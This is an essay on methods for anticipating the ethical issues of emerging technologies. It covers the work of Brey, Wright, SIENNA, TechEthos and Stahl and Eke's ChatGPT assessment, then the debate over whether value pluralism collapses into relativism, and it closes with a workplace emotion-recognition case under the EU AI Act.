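Many of the issues on ETICA's lists, such as responsibility and autonomy, were too general to help a designer decide what to change. Later researchers kept ETICA's practice of starting from many values but changed how analysts describe a technology, how they test it against a value, and whom they consult. They made less progress on ranking the issues.

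### Brey's three levels

Brey presented his own method, anticipatory technology ethics, in the 2012 article in which he criticised ETICA. He kept ETICA's three stages but asked analysts to examine a technology at three levels.

At the technology level, analysts consider a collection of related techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. At the artefact level, they consider the things and procedures people develop with those techniques, including reactors, bombs and some smoke detectors. At the application level, they consider how particular people use an artefact for a particular purpose. For example, Brey treats household chores, assisting disabled people and factory work as three applications of a service robot.

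An issue can arise at the technology or artefact level for several reasons. A feature may be controversial in itself, as when a video game degrades human beings. Nearly every use may have a bad consequence, as when petrol cars emit greenhouse gases. There may also be a foreseeable risk, such as phone companies tracking their customers. At the application level, analysts look at the purpose of the use and its side effects on users and others, such as the neighbours of a factory that emits toxic fumes.

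ETICA's philosophers had worked mainly from defining features. Brey wants analysts to study the technology, its artefacts and its applications, using different evidence for each. Engineers can describe the technology and the techniques they expect to develop. For artefacts and applications, analysts need forecasts, and should begin with published futures studies before questioning experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing specialists. They may also take ideas from science fiction if they then check whether the ideas are plausible. Sometimes they will have to make forecasts themselves, because forecasters don't always ask who might suffer harm or injustice.

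A complete analysis of this kind would cover health care, transport, defence and other fields, and would consider different users, places and habits of use within each. Brey calls this the ideal and accepts that analysts with limited time will do less. His method makes it easier to notice what an analysis has left out, but analysts still have to decide which applications deserve attention.

### From a value to conditions an analyst can check

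To identify issues, analysts compare their descriptions with a checklist of values that are widely accepted in society and in ethics. Brey grouped the values in his checklist under four headings.

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harms and risks | Bodily and psychological harm, environmental harm, harm to society |
| Rights | Freedom of speech, autonomy, informed consent, dignity, privacy, property, animal welfare |
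| Distributive justice | Fair shares of goods and risks, equal treatment, justice between generations |
| Well-being and the common good | Health, friendship, trust, knowledge, democracy, cultural diversity |

The list covers both consequences and rights, but it has no heading for what Nagel calls special obligations to particular people, so a doctor's promise to her patients would have to be listed under trust or privacy.

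A word such as "privacy" is still too vague to assess a system against, so Brey asks analysts to restate each value as real-world conditions that would realise or frustrate it. He describes information privacy as the right to control access to personal information about oneself, so the condition is that people can actually control that access. The analyst then asks whether the planned system is likely to give them this control.

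He mentions a fridge that tracks its contents and orders food by itself. Suppose a company plans to sell one that sends a record of everything its owner eats to the manufacturer, which passes it on to a supermarket. Brey's condition is too broad to test as a whole, so an analyst might divide it into four. The division and the findings here are invented.

| Condition | What the analyst finds in the plans | Met? |
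|---|---|---|
| The owner can find out who receives the record | The terms mention "partners" but do not name them | No |
| She can refuse a recipient and still use the fridge | Automatic ordering stops unless the supermarket gets the whole record | No |
| Her refusal takes effect | The manufacturer stops sending data the same day | Yes |
| She can delete old records | She can delete them from the fridge but not from the supermarket's computers | No |

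The three levels help the analyst see how far each problem extends. At the technology level, people will often not know what ambient intelligence devices, including these fridges, are collecting, because the computers are supposed to recede into the background. At the artefact level, any fridge that tracks its contents produces evidence of what a household eats. At the application level, the result depends on the home. A lodger who keeps his food in the fridge has no account with the manufacturer and controls nothing. Brey also points out that young children and some adults cannot give informed consent, so an owner with severe dementia might have every setting she needs and still lack control.

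This is much more useful to a designer than the word "privacy" on a list. She can name the recipients and send the supermarket an order for milk without sending the whole record. Brey calls this use of the results "design feedback". He also suggests that analysts advise governments and assign responsibilities to designers, users and others.

Turning a value into conditions is less neutral than it looks in the table. Suppose the owner willingly sends her record to the supermarket, her insurer and her employer. She has controlled access throughout, so on Brey's definition her information privacy is intact. Someone who thinks privacy depends on how much others know about a person would say she has very little left. The analyst has to choose between these definitions before writing any conditions. The analyst therefore faces disagreement about how to define a single value, as well as disagreement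 between values. Definitions will be harder to settle for dignity or "transcendent meaning", which is also on the checklist.

Brey acknowledges that any checklist is incomplete. Most would leave out robot rights, for example. He therefore recommends also reading the ethical literature, as ETICA's philosophers did, and consulting stakeholders' values or the analyst's own moral intuitions. At the evaluation stage, he asks analysts to consider how serious each issue is, how likely it is to matter in society and how it conflicts with other issues, but he does not give a procedure for weighing these factors.

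### Palm and Hansson's checklist and Wright's impact assessment

Two other methods from the same period rely more on the people developing a technology. Palm and Hansson proposed ethical technology assessment in 2006 to give designers and policy makers early signs of ethical problems. They intended to repeat the assessment throughout development, without trying to predict the distant future. Their checklist has only nine items, including privacy, sustainability, questions of control and power, and questions of gender, minorities and justice.

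Brey thought the list was too short and the method was vague about what analysts need to learn from developers. Bhalla, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancement of Ethical Frameworks and Outline of Detailed Ethics Framework*, agreed, and objected that the list omits autonomy, dignity, informed consent and distributive justice. The objection about justice seems too strong, since one of the nine items does mention it. These critics also do not discuss the fact that a team can go through nine topics every few months, as Palm and Hansson wanted, but is unlikely to do the same with ninety.

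David Wright's ethical impact assessment, published in 2011, is closer to the procedures that companies already use for privacy. He took his main headings from the principles of medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and added privacy and data protection. Under each heading he listed questions for the developer. For example, to test whether a service is open to everyone, the developer has to say whether all citizens will be able to use it and whether people without computer skills will get training.

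The assessment has six steps. The assessors decide whether a project needs a full assessment, plan it, identify the ethical impacts, evaluate them, carry out remedies, and review and audit the work. They consult stakeholders while identifying and evaluating the impacts, through workshops, consultations or surveys. This responds to a criticism from ETICA's own partners in Namur, who argued that experts may see issues differently from the people affected.

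Brey objected that Wright does not explain how participants can know what products and uses will emerge. He considered Wright's method better suited to a particular design project than to a technology still in the laboratory. For example, patients can say a good deal about a booking system their hospital has already chosen, but if engineers have only a new kind of sensor, a survey of patients will mostly record guesses.

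### SIENNA's seven steps

SIENNA, an EU-funded project, built on both traditions. Its researchers reported in 2021 that existing methods lacked detail and had too little testing on real cases. Brey, King and colleagues (2021), in *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies*, set out seven steps:

1. Specify the subject, aim and scope of the analysis.
2. Divide the subject into levels.
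3. Describe it, including likely future developments.
4. Identify its potential impacts and the people who have a stake in it.
5. Identify and specify the ethical issues.
6. Analyse those issues.
7. Evaluate them and make recommendations.

The first four steps describe the technology, and the ethical analysis begins at the fifth. Much of this is Brey's earlier method in a more careful order, though the researchers call his artefacts "products". They recommend different forecasting techniques for different steps and explain when to involve stakeholders. To identify issues, they combine the ethical literature, checklists, expert consultation and bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. The Delft philosophers had used bibliometrics for their term map.

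The SIENNA researchers developed the method through large studies of AI and robotics, human enhancement, and human genomics, so they have better evidence than most that it can work in different fields. But the same project designed the method and carried out the studies, so the studies provide less evidence of how it would work for a company without ethicists.

The seventh step, for which Brey and colleagues describe ways to make moral decisions and solve dilemmas, is optional. Skipping it is reasonable for researchers who want to inform a public debate and leave the decision to others, but a team that has to approve or reject a product would need it.

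### The TechEthos matrix

The EU funded TechEthos from 2021 to 2023 to study climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality. The project's researchers criticised earlier methods, including ETICA, in *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies* (Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that most of these methods assessed a technology only as it stood at one moment, without considering the future, and that most were not designed for a broad range of new technologies.

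These complaints fit some methods better than others. The complaint about time applies best to Wright, who examined what people already knew about a project. It applies less to ETICA, which looked 10 to 15 years ahead, as the project's own 2023 report acknowledged. That report instead criticised ETICA because "emerging" and "ICT" are hard to define. The complaint about breadth is fairer to ETICA, which considered only ICT, although Brey saw no reason why its method could not work for other technologies.

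In the 2023 report, Bhalla and colleagues also listed four gaps in Brey's method: it treated foresight as optional, relied on experts, did not specify time horizons and concentrated on negative effects. The first criticism seems unfair, because Brey made forecasting a requirement for artefacts and applications. The last is a real gap, because his checklist includes health and friendship but he tells analysts to look for features that could damage these values.

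The TechEthos matrix combines a revised version of Brey's method with Wright's impact assessment and futures studies. Analysts describe the technology and its uses, examine the beliefs and dilemmas behind the debate, identify values, assess impacts, construct scenarios, talk to developers and write questions for designers. They can change the order or return to an earlier element. Two elements are unusual:

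- Analysts compare the risks of using a technology with the risks of not using it. For example, people might suffer more if nobody removed carbon dioxide from the air than if somebody did.
- After a time, they check whether developers have changed anything as a result of the analysis.

The project developed a game to find out which values matter to the public, and citizens played it in Austria, the Czech Republic, Romania, Serbia, Spain and Sweden. It also held workshops with under-represented groups. Some of the advice on engaging with industry is weaker. The researchers suggest finding companies on LinkedIn and studying their websites and videos, but an analyst will learn from these what a company promises, not what its engineers worry about.

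In 2025, Bhalla and colleagues acknowledged that no company or organisation had yet tested or adopted the matrix, and that they did not know how effective it was. They were confident that it could help because of the methods and research behind it. But Wright's method has itself received only a form of official approval, when researchers based a European pre-standard on it in 2017. A pre-standard shows that experts accept a method, but showing that the method improves products requires comparing products developed with and without it.

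### Ninety-three issues for ChatGPT

Stahl and Eke (2023), in *The ethics of ChatGPT*, applied the older methods to a product that millions of people were already using. They thought that public discussion of ChatGPT focused on a few topics, such as students' essays, and paid too little attention to benefits. They combined the lists of issues from Brey's method, Wright's method and ETICA with a list of AI issues that academics had compiled for the European Parliament in 2020. This gave them 93 issues, some of which overlapped.

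For each issue, they wrote a short account of how ChatGPT might affect it for better and for worse. They then rated each effect from 1 to 3 on its likelihood and on the severity of the harm or size of the benefit. They multiplied the two ratings to give every issue one score for benefit and one for harm, each with a maximum of 9. They checked each other's work and published the spreadsheet so that readers could examine their reasons.

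Eleven issues received the maximum benefit score, including health, sustainability, animal welfare and the labour market. Thirty received the maximum harm score. Stahl and Eke sorted these into social justice and rights, individual needs, culture and identity, and the environment. They also subtracted the harm score from the benefit score. The balance was positive for physical health because doctors could use ChatGPT to support clinical decisions. It was negative for responsibility and accountability because Stahl and Eke expected powerful organisations to use ChatGPT to confuse public debate and avoid blame.

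Thirty harms tied at the top score of 9, so the scores could not rank them. Ties were inevitable because each score was the product of two numbers from 1 to 3, which allows only six results (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9) for 93 issues. A scale from 1 to 10 would have separated more of them, but the analysts would then have had to justify giving a harm a 7 rather than a 6.

The arithmetic creates other problems too. An unlikely disaster (1 × 3) gets the same score as a nearly certain nuisance (3 × 1). An issue with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 9 has the same balance as an issue with 1 and 1, although the first matters far more. The balance also does not show who is affected. If ChatGPT helps large companies and excludes poor people, the companies' gain does not make up for the exclusion.

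The overlaps also affect the count of thirty, because one concern can be counted several times. Autonomy appears separately on all three of the older lists, and informed consent on two. Agreement between the lists does not provide much independent support, because the three methods drew on one another.

Stahl and Eke present their scores as interpretations and say that other people using the same method could reach different conclusions. They tested how complete their list of concerns was by comparing it with recent publications and with the dangerous requests that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse. They found every concern from these sources on their list or implied by it. The test was easy to pass, because they write that the most serious concerns cover "pretty much any aspect of life", and an entry as broad as "harms to society" fits almost any problem discovered later.

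Stahl and Eke's analysis also concerns ChatGPT as it was in 2023, when it mainly answered questions in text. They considered only its immediate consequences and assumed that everyone would have free access, although a better version already cost $20 a month. By late 2026, people also use such models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so many of the 2023 ratings of likelihood and severity need revision, though the list itself has held up better.

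### Issues as affordances

In *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT*, Stahl (2025) returned to the subject and asked instead where the ethical issues of such a system are. They cannot be in the program alone, since a person can use it to cheat on an assignment or to write code for humanitarian aid. They also cannot be in the user's intentions alone, because the program's capabilities influence what people do with it.

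Stahl's answer uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that depends on both a thing and its user. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting to an adult but perhaps not to a small child. Stahl adds that affordances also depend on the surroundings. A bicycle affords travel to someone who knows what it is and has a road, but not to someone in a swamp. He argues that the ethical issues of ChatGPT likewise depend on the program, the user and what he calls the AI ecosystem, which includes laws, companies, institutions and other technologies.

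Cheating is his clearest example. If a university treats any use of ChatGPT as an offence, cheating becomes a prominent feature of the program for its staff and students. If the university teaches students to use it openly and to show their own contribution, the same program may become a way to help them. Whoever writes the policy is therefore part of the situation it addresses.

This is a serious problem for the 2023 scores. If the severity of cheating depends on how a university sets and marks its assignments, one number for "ChatGPT" cannot be right for every university. An analyst should rate a use in a particular setting, as Brey's application level suggests, and rate it again after the rules change. Stahl therefore recommends tentative governance that people can revise as they learn.

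But he may attribute too much to the framing. Under a relaxed policy, a student who hands in a generated essay no longer deceives anyone, but she may still not have learned to write. Some harms also have little to do with what a program lets its users do. For example, the underpaid Kenyan workers who helped make ChatGPT's output less toxic suffered before any user opened the program.

The 2025 article is also pluralist about theory. Stahl writes that Kantian, utilitarian and virtue ethics all capture part of how people think about right and wrong, and that a single theory governing the others is probably neither achievable nor desirable. He expects moral debate to continue without being settled, and leaves conflicts between values unresolved.

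### Counting what the literature discusses

In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, Hagendorff (2024) compiled a much longer list by a method closer to ETICA's descriptive pluralism. He reviewed work on systems that produce text, images and other content. His search of three databases and an AI-based search tool returned 1,674 results, and 162 papers remained after he removed duplicates and screened the rest. He found 17 more through reference lists and by monitoring new publications. He then read the 179 papers paragraph by paragraph and recorded every new normative argument, principle or risk, identifying 378 issues in 19 topic areas.

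He ranked the areas by how often the papers mentioned them. Fairness came first, followed by safety, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model produces) and privacy. Several of these topics were new or much more prominent than in earlier reviews of AI ethics. Accountability was less prominent, and he placed it among the miscellaneous topics at the end.

Stahl and Eke, by contrast, judged that ChatGPT would do more harm than good in areas including responsibility and accountability. The results are compatible because Hagendorff measured attention by counting mentions, while Stahl and Eke estimated impact. A government would put accountability near the bottom if it relied on the count of mentions and near the top if it relied on the estimates.

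Hagendorff says his ranking is in "descending order of importance", but he gives good reasons to distrust it. Authors copy concerns from one another, and repetition makes a risk look better established than it is. He traced the claim that language models help people create pathogens to a handful of experiments, which he thought too weak to support it. He also argued that authors exaggerate carbon emissions, because a model emits less than a person doing the same task. That comparison leaves out the extra tasks people will do once a model makes them easier.

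His warning about repetition still holds, but his verdicts on particular risks are out of date. He stopped collecting papers in January 2024, and models have since become far more capable, including at hacking, another fear he considered poorly supported. Weak evidence for a risk then is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it now. He also noted that the literature rarely considered agents or effects on animals.

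### Do the lists only get longer?

Palm and Hansson's 2006 list had nine items. Counting subheadings separately, Brey's checklist has 34 entries and Stahl and Eke's merged list has 93. Hagendorff found 378 issues. The common objection to all these methods is that analysts keep adding issues without saying what to do first. A developer who spent two minutes on each entry would need about three hours for Stahl and Eke's list and more than twelve for Hagendorff's.

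Some of the growth in these figures comes from differences in how the authors divided their subjects. Palm and Hansson count privacy as a single item, while Brey lists information, bodily and relational privacy under it. A longer list may therefore include old problems split into parts as well as new ones.

Defenders of long lists can reply that we have to identify the issues before choosing among them. Stahl and Eke deliberately left out how to address the issues because they first wanted to show how many there were beyond students' essays. The reply has some force, because a short list drawn up in advance can exclude the problem that later matters most. Hagendorff's finding about accountability illustrates the danger of narrowing the list by popularity.

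But if a long list of issues is not ranked, its readers will still choose among them, often for arbitrary reasons. A busy manager may read only the first page, or pick the issues that journalists are asking about. Researchers who argue that coverage comes first therefore need to say who will choose afterwards and on what basis. Brey's method and SIENNA's both leave much of this to the user.

Analysts can at least shorten a list without ranking the values on it. Wright's first step screens out projects that do not need a full assessment. Brey's conditions let an analyst set aside values that a device is unlikely to affect, such as freedom of assembly in the case of the ordering fridge. She can also remove duplicates and separate out problems that the company can fix without giving up anything else of value, such as the unnamed "partners" in the manufacturer's terms.

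The remaining work is shorter but harder. Suppose the fridge's owner has early dementia and sometimes forgets to eat. Her son wants to see the fridge's record every evening, and she does not want him to. The analyst can state and check the conditions for the owner's privacy and for her health, but will find that the fridge cannot meet both in this home. Adding more values to the checklist will not settle which should take priority.

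## Whose values count, and does pluralism collapse into relativism?

The analyst who assessed the ordering fridge took privacy and health from someone else's checklist. Another family might put a son's duty to look after his mother first, or find it absurd that she would hide her meals from him. An analyst who accepts that there are many values therefore has to justify including some and leaving out others, and say who decides.

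The problem is more serious when someone appeals to a value to defend an injustice. Suppose a government wants software to pick out members of an ethnic minority for extra surveillance, and officials defend the plan in the name of social harmony, which many people value. If the analyst accepts values simply because people hold them, her pluralism has become relativism, because she can add equality to her list but cannot say that the officials are wrong to ignore it.

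Pluralists in ICT ethics have looked for a limit to pluralism in the values that all human beings share, in the idea that cultures interpret the same value differently, and in fair procedures. We can test each proposed limit by asking whether it rules out the surveillance software and whether it settles the disagreement between mother and son.

### Moor's core values

In his 1996 address *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, Moor argued that cultural relativism makes computer ethics impossible. If local customs decide what is right, nobody can say which customs apply to a web page that comes from one country, passes through several and appears on a screen in another. There may also be no customs anywhere for a new use of computers.

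Moor also identified the Many/Any Fallacy, which is to conclude that any custom is acceptable because many are. A travel agent can send someone from Boston to Madrid by many routes, for example, but not through the centre of the Earth.

Moor proposed seven core values for judging which customs are unacceptable: life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security. Humans need food and have to raise their young, so a culture that neglected these values completely would not last long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wiener had already discussed how information technology affects a very similar set of values, though his included health and opportunities. Such a list does not depend on a political agreement, as the EU Charter does.

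The argument from survival excludes less than it seems to. Moor admitted that cultures may distribute these goods unequally, and that even the worst villain wants them for himself. A government that spies on a minority may make the majority feel secure, and such a society can survive for generations. Moor therefore added what he called the ethical point of view, which requires people to respect others and their core values. This requirement rules out the surveillance software, but it does not follow from what a culture needs to survive.

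Moor tested his approach on six policies for a website that might store a cookie, a record of a user's preferences, on the user's hard disk.

| Policy | Moor's judgement |
|---|---|
| Destroy information on the disk | Unacceptable |
| Take information without the user's knowledge | Unacceptable |
| Leave a cookie without telling her | Better, but perhaps deceptive |
| Leave a cookie and tell her | Better than a secret cookie |
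| Leave and take nothing permanent | Perfectly acceptable |
| Tell her and let her accept or refuse cookies | Best |

He expected people who respect others to agree about the worst policies and to differ somewhat about the rest. He also thought many of these differences would be about facts. Someone might prefer a site without cookies, for example, because she expects users to misunderstand what they are accepting. Some people do dismiss consent banners without reading them, which gives her view some support.

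Moor treated ability and security as core values without ranking them, and he did not say whether a site that openly leaves a cookie is better than one that leaves none. The first is more useful to a returning visitor, and the second protects her better from anyone who gets hold of the cookie file. The fridge case raises the same difficulty, because the son can appeal to his mother's life and security while she appeals to her freedom. Moor accepted that some disagreement would remain after people had examined the facts, imagined themselves in each other's position and compared similar cases. He was more worried that people would not debate the issues at all.

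### One value, several interpretations

Charles Ess, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, wanted a global ethics with more room for cultural difference. In *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, he granted that countries can agree on common standards for economic reasons. China, for example, accepted international protections for medical research subjects as a condition of joining the World Trade Organization, although these were alien to its medical traditions. But such agreements cover only what countries have in common.

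Ess was concerned about what he called computer-mediated colonization, in which designers spread their own culture's values through technology. *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* (Ess, 2020) gives the example of an information system for three Aboriginal peoples in Australia. Western designers tended to assume that information should be open and equally accessible. These communities restrict some knowledge to certain people and have rules against speaking the names of the dead. A designer who gave every user the same access would have overridden these rules without arguing against them.

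Ess's alternative is *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "towards one". He took the idea from Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy". An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. The two meanings differ, but both depend on health, whereas the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the sports equipment, are unrelated. Ess suggests that the norms of different cultures can be related as the two meanings of "healthy" are, as different interpretations of one value.

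Ess and his colleagues met a simple case while writing guidelines for internet researchers. Norway restricted the recording of people in public places much more tightly than the United States did, but the rules in both countries depended on what people there could expect. Privacy in Europe and Asia is a harder case. Many Western thinkers see a person as a separate individual with a right to privacy. Confucians understand a person through her relationships, and Buddhists see the self as an illusion to overcome, so a wish for individual privacy can seem shameful. According to Ess, Germans and Americans protect privacy mainly as an individual's good, while people in China and Thailand protect it mainly as a good of the family or group. He interprets both practices as pointing towards privacy.

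This helps with part of the fridge problem. A designer with the individual conception would let the mother control the record, and one with the family conception would let the household control it. Both would stop the manufacturer from passing the record to a supermarket. Regulators in Berlin and Bangkok could therefore agree on that restriction without agreeing on what a person is.

Ess's idea could not settle the disagreement between mother and son, because she can appeal to the individual conception of privacy and he to the family one. Asking which culture the family belongs to would not help either. Ess reports that young people in Japan, Thailand and China increasingly insist on individual privacy, so members of one family may disagree about their own tradition.

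It can also be hard to tell whether two practices point towards the same value. Ess notes that governments in Thailand, China and Hong Kong justified data protection mainly on the grounds that it helps online commerce. A government that protects customers only so that they keep buying might drop the protection if they would buy without it. Its law may match a German one without being an interpretation of the same value. Such a match looks more like the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which different communities accept some of the same principles, and Ess wanted to go beyond that.

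### Hiruta's objections and Ess's restatement

In 2006, Kei Hiruta replied to an earlier version of the theory. He argued that Ess had combined two kinds of diversity, and that the theory would be clearer in three layers that separated accepting different cultures from accepting different ethical theories. Ess's comparison of privacy law illustrates the problem. He describes the American approach as more utilitarian and the European one as closer to duty-based ethics, but many Americans are not utilitarians, and people from the same town can hold different ethical theories.

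Hiruta also found Ess's reasons for thinking pluralism desirable more persuasive than his reasons for thinking it necessary, which he considered weak as social science. Ess had argued, for instance, that monism can encourage violence by leading people to impose their norms on others, and that relativism can do so by leaving force as the only way to settle a conflict. These are claims about causes, and wars have many causes besides people's theories of ethics. Finally, Hiruta thought Ess was unclear about what counts as a shared response to an ethical problem and too optimistic about dialogue and education.

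In the 2020 article, Ess distinguished his view more carefully from other kinds of pluralism, and relied heavily on practical wisdom to judge whether a practice really is an interpretation of a shared norm. He also replied to the Confucian ethicist Pak-Hang Wong, who had objected that people could misuse the theory to justify evils, that it tolerated too much, and that it could not resolve conflicts. Ess conceded that misuse was possible, as with any moral doctrine, but answered that people with practical wisdom recognise and correct their mistakes. This answer offers little to people who are harmed before the mistakes are corrected.

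Ess's most important concession was that people must sometimes take a stand that comes close to monism. He said that he starts from human freedom, as Kant does, and derives respect, equality and rights from it, including a right to disobey. He called for being "pluralistic about ethical pluralism", treating it as one tool among several. He needs the other tools for a case like the surveillance software, which officials could present as their culture's interpretation of harmony, an ideal he himself admires in Confucian thought. He would have to reject the software on grounds of freedom and equality, because an injustice can also point towards a shared value.

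Ess also argues that relativism is self-contradictory, because relativists demand tolerance from everyone while denying that any norm applies to everyone. This argument works only against relativists who make that demand. Relativists who drop it can be consistent, but they lose the tolerance that made relativism attractive and have no basis for objecting to a culture that conquers its neighbours.

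### What do the interpretations point towards?

In *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism*, the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom (2021) suggests that people can observe the "one", which he argues consists of the norms that happen to prevail in the world at a particular time. His example is the traditional Thai view that the more power a person has, the more privacy others should give her. Many young Thais now reject this view and want privacy for everyone. Hongladarom says this is simply because privacy as a right is the norm in today's globalised society, not because Western norms are superior.

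He admits that a strictly hierarchical society might have an "endpoint" of its own, with privacy as a privilege. The two societies could still agree at a more general level, for example that killing is wrong. He argues that this is not relativism, because societies that trade and communicate cannot diverge far and because he justifies norms by whether they help people achieve goals they cherish.

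But if equal rights are right because most people now accept them, they would stop being right if most people changed their minds. Hongladarom accepts this but considers such a reversal very unlikely. His view also gives too little support to reformers, such as people who opposed slavery when most societies accepted it. He makes a better argument elsewhere in the article, that privacy protects people from those with excessive power over them. That is a good reason to extend privacy to ordinary people even in a society where hardly anyone thinks they should have it.

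Other scholars have proposed different candidates for the "one". Ess (2021), in *2021 Summer Issue Special*, describes an article by Rockwell Clancy on China's social credit rating, which many Western critics see as a threat to privacy. Clancy treats it as one way of achieving a functioning large-scale society, which Western countries pursue by other means. This may help critics understand why China adopted the system. But as a moral standard, a functioning society is so general that the officials with the surveillance software could also claim to serve it.

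Ayesha Gautam and Deepa Singh, whose work Ess discusses in the same article, doubt that a theory with Greek roots can escape its origins. They recommend *Samvād*, an Indian tradition of structured dialogue in which participants do not try to erase their differences. They let context determine how the two sides relate instead of fixing principles beforehand. They still expect honesty, mutual respect and good faith, so some values are in place before the dialogue begins.

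### Working norms out with the people affected

Philippe Goujon and Stephen Rainey, the Namur partners in ETICA, also relied on dialogue, but within European research policy. According to CORDIS, they began by asking how a norm comes to be a norm for anyone. People can accept a norm only if they understand it, and their understanding depends on their history, culture and religion. Experts often overlook this and assume that a well-meant rule will be obvious to everyone.

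Experts also see problems through the habits of their own field. A security engineer examining the fridge might worry about hackers, and a lawyer about a missing consent form. The mother might mind most that her son will call whenever she skips supper. Goujon and Rainey therefore wanted assessors to ask who something is an issue for, why it arises and on what basis someone has called it an issue. They would keep checklists as a starting point for reflection, and experts would provide background but not decide what the issues are. They also required that participants rule out no point of view in principle and have a fair way to reach as much agreement as possible.

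Goujon, Marabelli and colleagues argue in *Conditions for an Effectiveness of Ethical Reflexivity in ICT-Based Projects* that if analysts only deduce consequences from principles they accepted beforehand, ethics remains separate from the technical work and has little effect on it.

EGAIS, a sister project on the ethical governance of emerging technologies, looked for evidence of this separation. CORDIS reports that its researchers contacted 73 leaders of EU-funded projects on ambient intelligence, received 19 completed questionnaires, and added four projects with public documents. Most projects had not considered ethical and social issues in their research design or later, and the issues that came up mostly concerned privacy and data security. The real situation may have been worse, since leaders who had thought about ethics were probably more willing to answer.

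The EGAIS researchers called their solution "comprehensive proceduralism". They thought that assessors who rely on rules alone can follow every rule and still neglect the people concerned. Assessors who begin with fixed values risk imposing their own ideals on citizens. The researchers therefore combined rules for a fair discussion, attention to the context in which people will use the technology and be affected by it, and values that the participants examine together.

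In practice, the research team would include real users, members of civil society, anthropologists, sociologists and philosophers as well as engineers. For the fridge, the company might invite people with early dementia, their relatives and paid carers. The team would present a scenario in which the fridge is already in the kitchen and let conflicts between the participants emerge. Everyone would then ask why a value matters to them and why it should matter to anyone else. The son might realise that he wants to know whether his mother has eaten but does not need to know what. The group could then propose that the fridge alert a relative only after a day without food, and only if the owner has agreed to this in advance.

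No checklist would have produced that proposal. The question of why a value should matter to anyone else is also difficult for the officials with the surveillance software, who would have to give the minority a reason to accept it. Keeping the minority out of the discussion would break the rule against excluding points of view.

However, a procedure can block the software only if the officials accept that the minority has an equal right to be heard, which is itself a moral commitment. The organisers also have to decide who is affected before anyone can discuss what matters. Paid carers may not feel free to contradict the family that employs them, and a woman with advanced dementia may be unable to take part. Even a fair discussion can end in an agreement that harms people who were not there.

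Stahl met a similar difficulty with emancipation. Ess reports that Stahl wanted researchers to let people define emancipation for themselves, so that scholars would not impose their own version. If a group defined it as obedience to its elders, the researcher would have to accept the definition or appeal to a standard the group had not chosen.

### Research ethics review

The EU's own ethics review of research was much less open. Stahl explains that under the Seventh Framework Programme, applicants for ICT funding filled in an ethics checklist. Technical experts looked at it while evaluating the proposal, and an ethics panel reviewed the project only if those experts flagged it. In a working paper with Rainey and Goujon, Stahl traced this kind of review to biomedical ethics.

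A procedure from medicine is well suited to protecting study participants. If the fridge company tested a prototype in twenty homes, a panel could check that every volunteer had consented and that the data were secure. The larger question is what happens when the fridge has millions of owners who are not research subjects. Stahl sorted the issues ETICA had found by whether the checklist and panel would probably deal with them. He expected them to catch well-established issues, was unsure about others, and thought they would probably miss a third group.

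The EGAIS researchers had a more basic objection. They said that assessors tend to check whether a project meets legal or moral criteria without asking whether the criteria are legitimate. The values that count are then those of whoever wrote the criteria, and neither the applicants nor the public gets a chance to question them.

Even so, with fixed criteria, all applicants answer the same questions and reviewers can get through many proposals. A firm requirement of consent also protects a volunteer when everyone else in the discussion wants the study to go ahead. People who want to open every norm to discussion have to explain what would protect her without that requirement.

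### Equal respect as the limit

Moor's approach protects most clearly against relativism, if the analyst includes his requirement of respect. She can then reject the surveillance software because it takes freedom and security from the minority for the benefit of others. She does not have to decide whether harmony is a value or wait for the officials to join a discussion. Ess reaches the same result only by relying on his commitment to freedom and equality. The procedural approach depends on equal standing among the participants, and on people being willing to grant it.

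All of them therefore need some form of the idea that other people count equally. A relativist can ask why anyone should accept that idea, and none of these authors has an argument that would convince someone who denies it. But the relativist cannot refute it by pointing out that cultures differ, because that would be the Many/Any Fallacy again. Monists can face the same problem. Hare, for example, gave equal weight to everyone's preferences, and he too would have to answer someone who did not care about other people's preferences.

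Equal respect also does not turn pluralism back into monism, because it determines whose values count but not how much freedom, security or knowledge each person should give up for the sake of another good. An analyst can use it to reject secret cookies, the surveillance of a minority and perhaps the fridge company's unnamed "partners", and to insist that the mother take part in any decision about her own record. But it does not settle whether her wish to be left alone should outweigh her son's fear that she will stop eating, since she and her son count equally and both are sincere.

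## What goes wrong when an ambiguous case must be decided without a general rule?

A conflict like the one between mother and son is harder to settle at work, where one side can give orders to the other. In an invented case, a haulage firm with 300 drivers puts a camera in every cab. Software analyses the driver's face and voice, infers whether he is stressed or angry, and alerts a manager, who can phone him, tell him to stop, or give his next job to somebody else.

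The firm has good reasons. An angry driver may speed or follow too closely, and a 40-tonne lorry can kill people who never agreed to take risks for the firm. An employer also owes its staff some care, and a driver under severe strain may need help before he asks for it.

The drivers have good reasons to object. Many sleep in their cabs, so the camera is in their bedroom. They lose control over who knows how they feel, and they may lose work when the software mistakes a frown for anger. They may also stop arguing with managers about impossible delivery times, in case the camera picks up their anger afterwards. The camera may protect their health by preventing injuries, but feeling watched all day may make them more stressed.

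### What the EU's AI Act leaves open

The EU has a clear rule, which might seem to be all the firm needs. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to suppliers as well as employers. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) welcomes the addition of the ban to the Commission's original 2021 proposal.

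The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies only to systems that meet all of its conditions, which limits it to very specific uses. An explanatory passage in the Act lists emotions such as anger, shame and amusement, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

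The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these terms. The table gives some examples from that text.
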